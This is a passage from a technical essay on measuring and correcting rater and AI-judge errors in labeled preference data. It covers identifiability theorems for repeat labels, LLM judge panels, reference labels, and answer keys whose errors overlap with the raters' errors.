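Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, prove that three repeat labels are enough to reveal how often raters are wrong on a particular kind of item, and that two generally aren't. The three unknowns for a comparison are the chance that the first response is better and the raters' error rate for each of the two possible answers. Two interchangeable labels provide only two independent frequencies, and a third label adds the third.

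They give an example of two explanations that fit the same pairs of labels:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First response is better | 70% | 80% |
| Error rate when the first is better | 20% | 24.2% |
| Error rate when the second is better | 20% | 7% |
| Both labels favor the first | 46% | 46% |
| Both labels favor the second | 22% | 22% |
| Three labels would all favor the first | 36.1% | 34.8% |

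The theorem has several conditions:

- Given the item's features and its correct answer, the labels are independent and follow the same error rates.
- The labels are informative, meaning that the chance of a vote for the first response depends on which response is better.
- Both answers are possible for items with these features.
- The developer knows the exact frequency of each combination of labels, which in practice requires many similar items.

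Even then, two solutions remain, identical except that the two answers are swapped. To choose between them, the developer has to assume, as with a Dawid-Skene model, that raters are usually right.

The theorem treats an item as a set of features, so its error rates describe all items that share those features. For a single comparison with one fixed correct answer, votes reveal only the vote share, no matter how many there are.

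Pooling can supply the missing labels. Liu and colleagues discuss methods that borrow one label from each of an item's two nearest neighbors, assuming all three items have the same correct answer. In an image dataset, this assumption held for more than 99% of items when the features used to find neighbors came from a network trained on correct labels, but for only around 80% when the network was trained on noisy ones. They also prove that one label per item can be enough if every item in a group has the same error rates and the items have at least two informative features that are independent given the correct answer, because the features then act like additional raters. That independence is doubtful for preference data, where features such as length and formatting often occur together whether or not the response is good.

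Independence between labels is just as important. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three labels may no longer be enough if they depend on each other given the correct answer. Its labels describe different objects in the same image, but raters who share a misconception create a similar problem. Other methods use stronger assumptions instead of more labels. For example, *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) needs only noisy labels because it assumes that error rates depend only on the correct answer, not on the item.

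### A consistent majority can still be wrong

As the earlier cases A (traps) and B (exceptions) showed, extra votes can't reveal whether a consistent majority is right. The three-label theorem doesn't change this, because its independence condition excludes items that mislead most raters while looking like ordinary ones. If a developer fitted the theorem's model to case A, the estimates would be that raters are right 80% of the time on every item and that a fifth of the items are exceptions, as in case B. The developer would then trust the majority on the items where it is wrong.

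More labels from a biased source can make an estimate less accurate. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to combine recorded outcomes with annotators' guesses about what would have happened under other decisions. As annotations are added, the estimate's error approaches a limit set by the annotators' bias. In some cases a moderate number of annotations is best, because beyond that the biased guesses increasingly outweigh the recorded outcomes.

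Panels of language models often reach wrong verdicts. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested panels of 5 to 17 models on five benchmarks and developed a score that estimates the risk of a wrong verdict without using correct answers. The score uses how uncertain the models are, how well their stated confidence fits the rest of the panel, and, where available, how much their answers change when the researchers reverse the order of the responses or alter the instructions.

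| Benchmark | Judges | Majority wrong | Majority wrong on the half of items with the lowest estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% |

Changing the conditions of a comparison can reveal errors that repeating it misses. If a panel's verdict reverses when the responses swap places, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if both were unanimous. But this method can't detect a misconception that produces the same wrong verdict under every rewording. Ba and colleagues needed the benchmarks' answer keys to find the errors that remained among the low-risk items on all five benchmarks.

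### Using a few trustworthy answers

A few reference labels can settle questions that no number of votes can. Suppose a trustworthy source checks ten items on which a single label went against the answer suggested by the features. In cases A and C, the suggested answer is always correct, so the source will reject all ten labels. In case B, half of the dissenting labels are right, so the source would reject all ten only about once in a thousand tries. If the source rejects all ten, the two-label test can then distinguish case A from case C.

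The same approach works for comparing a real reward model with a panel. Suppose they disagree on 10% of items. With 100 reference labels on randomly chosen items, only about ten would help show which is more accurate, and the estimated difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about three percentage points. If all 100 labels were on items where the two disagree, the standard error would be at most one point. Reference labels on random items are still needed to find mistakes that the model and the panel share.

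Developers can also use reference labels to measure each rater's accuracy. Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024), in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, use these measurements to weight votes by the log-odds rule, and stop collecting labels for an item once its answer is probable enough. In simulations with ten raters who were right 80–100% of the time, their method covered 4,517 items with 15,000 labels, at an error rate of 0.83%. A majority vote of five covered 3,000 items with the same number of labels, at an error rate of 0.86%. When raters were right 60–90% of the time, their method covered 3,690 items.

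These savings don't count the labels needed to test the raters. In a later experiment with 1,050 factory images, Kumar and colleagues reserved 105 for testing. Testing ten raters on each would take 1,050 labels, a large addition to training budgets of 250 to 4,000. This matters less for a permanent workforce whose test results remain useful for later projects. The simulated raters also made independent errors at fixed rates, as the method assumes. The researchers work for a company that sells image-labeling services.

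*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) split several benchmarks in half and used one half as reference labels for assessing AI judges. JudgeBench has 350 comparisons with objectively correct answers, so 175 could be used to assess 38 judges. A simple majority was right 70.4% of the time, and weighting judges by their measured accuracy raised this to 73.9%. Using only the three best judges, also weighted, gave 80.3%. On RewardBench, with about 1,490 reference labels, the three figures were 90.2%, 93.6% and 95.7%. On both benchmarks, identifying a few good judges helped more than reweighting the whole panel.

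Li also used between 20 and several hundred reference labels to calibrate the panel's probabilities. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a target loss with 75 labels, while the five best judges needed more than 300. However, the calibrated losses are implausibly low. On JudgeBench, even the simple majority's loss fell to 0.023, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 98%. That is too confident for votes that are right 70% of the time. The answer key may have listed the better response in the same position nearly every time, in which case calibration would have learned the position. So these results are weak evidence for how many reference labels calibration needs.

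If the developer only wants an average, such as how often one chatbot beats another, a cheap judge can rate every item and an expert can check a random share. The expert's answers measure the judge's average error, which the developer subtracts. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the best share to check depends on the relative costs and on how far the judge departs from the expert. For a correction of this kind, it is

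√( (c / C) × M / (V − M) ),

where c and C are the costs of a cheap and an expert rating, M is the mean squared difference between them, and V is the variance of the expert's ratings. The formula applies when the result is below one. Suppose a judge costs 1% as much as the expert and contradicts the expert on 15% of evenly balanced comparisons. The developer should then send about 12% of items to the expert. This costs 30% less than using the expert alone for equal precision, a modest saving given how cheap the judge is.

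Reference labels can also serve as training data. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared high-quality labels at an assumed price of $1 with weak ones at $0.10, averaging results over five tasks with two possible answers. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above that. The thresholds depend on the tasks and prices, but the pattern makes sense because a small budget buys too few high-quality labels to train on, while a large one buys enough to make weak labels unnecessary.

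### When the reference answers share the raters' errors

All these methods assume that the reference answers don't repeat the raters' mistakes. Cheng and colleagues mention a dataset of skin lesions in which biopsies confirmed the malignant cases but a consensus of physicians determined the benign ones. If most physicians would miss a malignant lesion, the dataset could list it as benign. A physician or AI model that correctly identified it as malignant would then get a lower score.

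Suppose a panel is wrong on 15% of items, and the reference labels have the same error on half of those items and are correct on all others. The panel agrees with the reference labels on 92.5% of items. A perfect rater also agrees with them on 92.5%, because they are wrong on the other 7.5%, so the developer would conclude that the panel and the perfect rater are equally accurate. If the reference labels shared more than half of the panel's errors, the panel would appear more accurate than the perfect rater, and a developer who weighted raters by measured accuracy would give the panel more weight.

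Mistakes in the answer key do much less harm when they are independent of the raters' mistakes. The key still ranks raters in the right order, as it does when a reward model's predictions serve as the key, and a developer who knows the key's error rate can correct the raters' measured accuracy. A less accurate source that reaches its answers differently can therefore be a better check than an expert who shares the raters' misconceptions.
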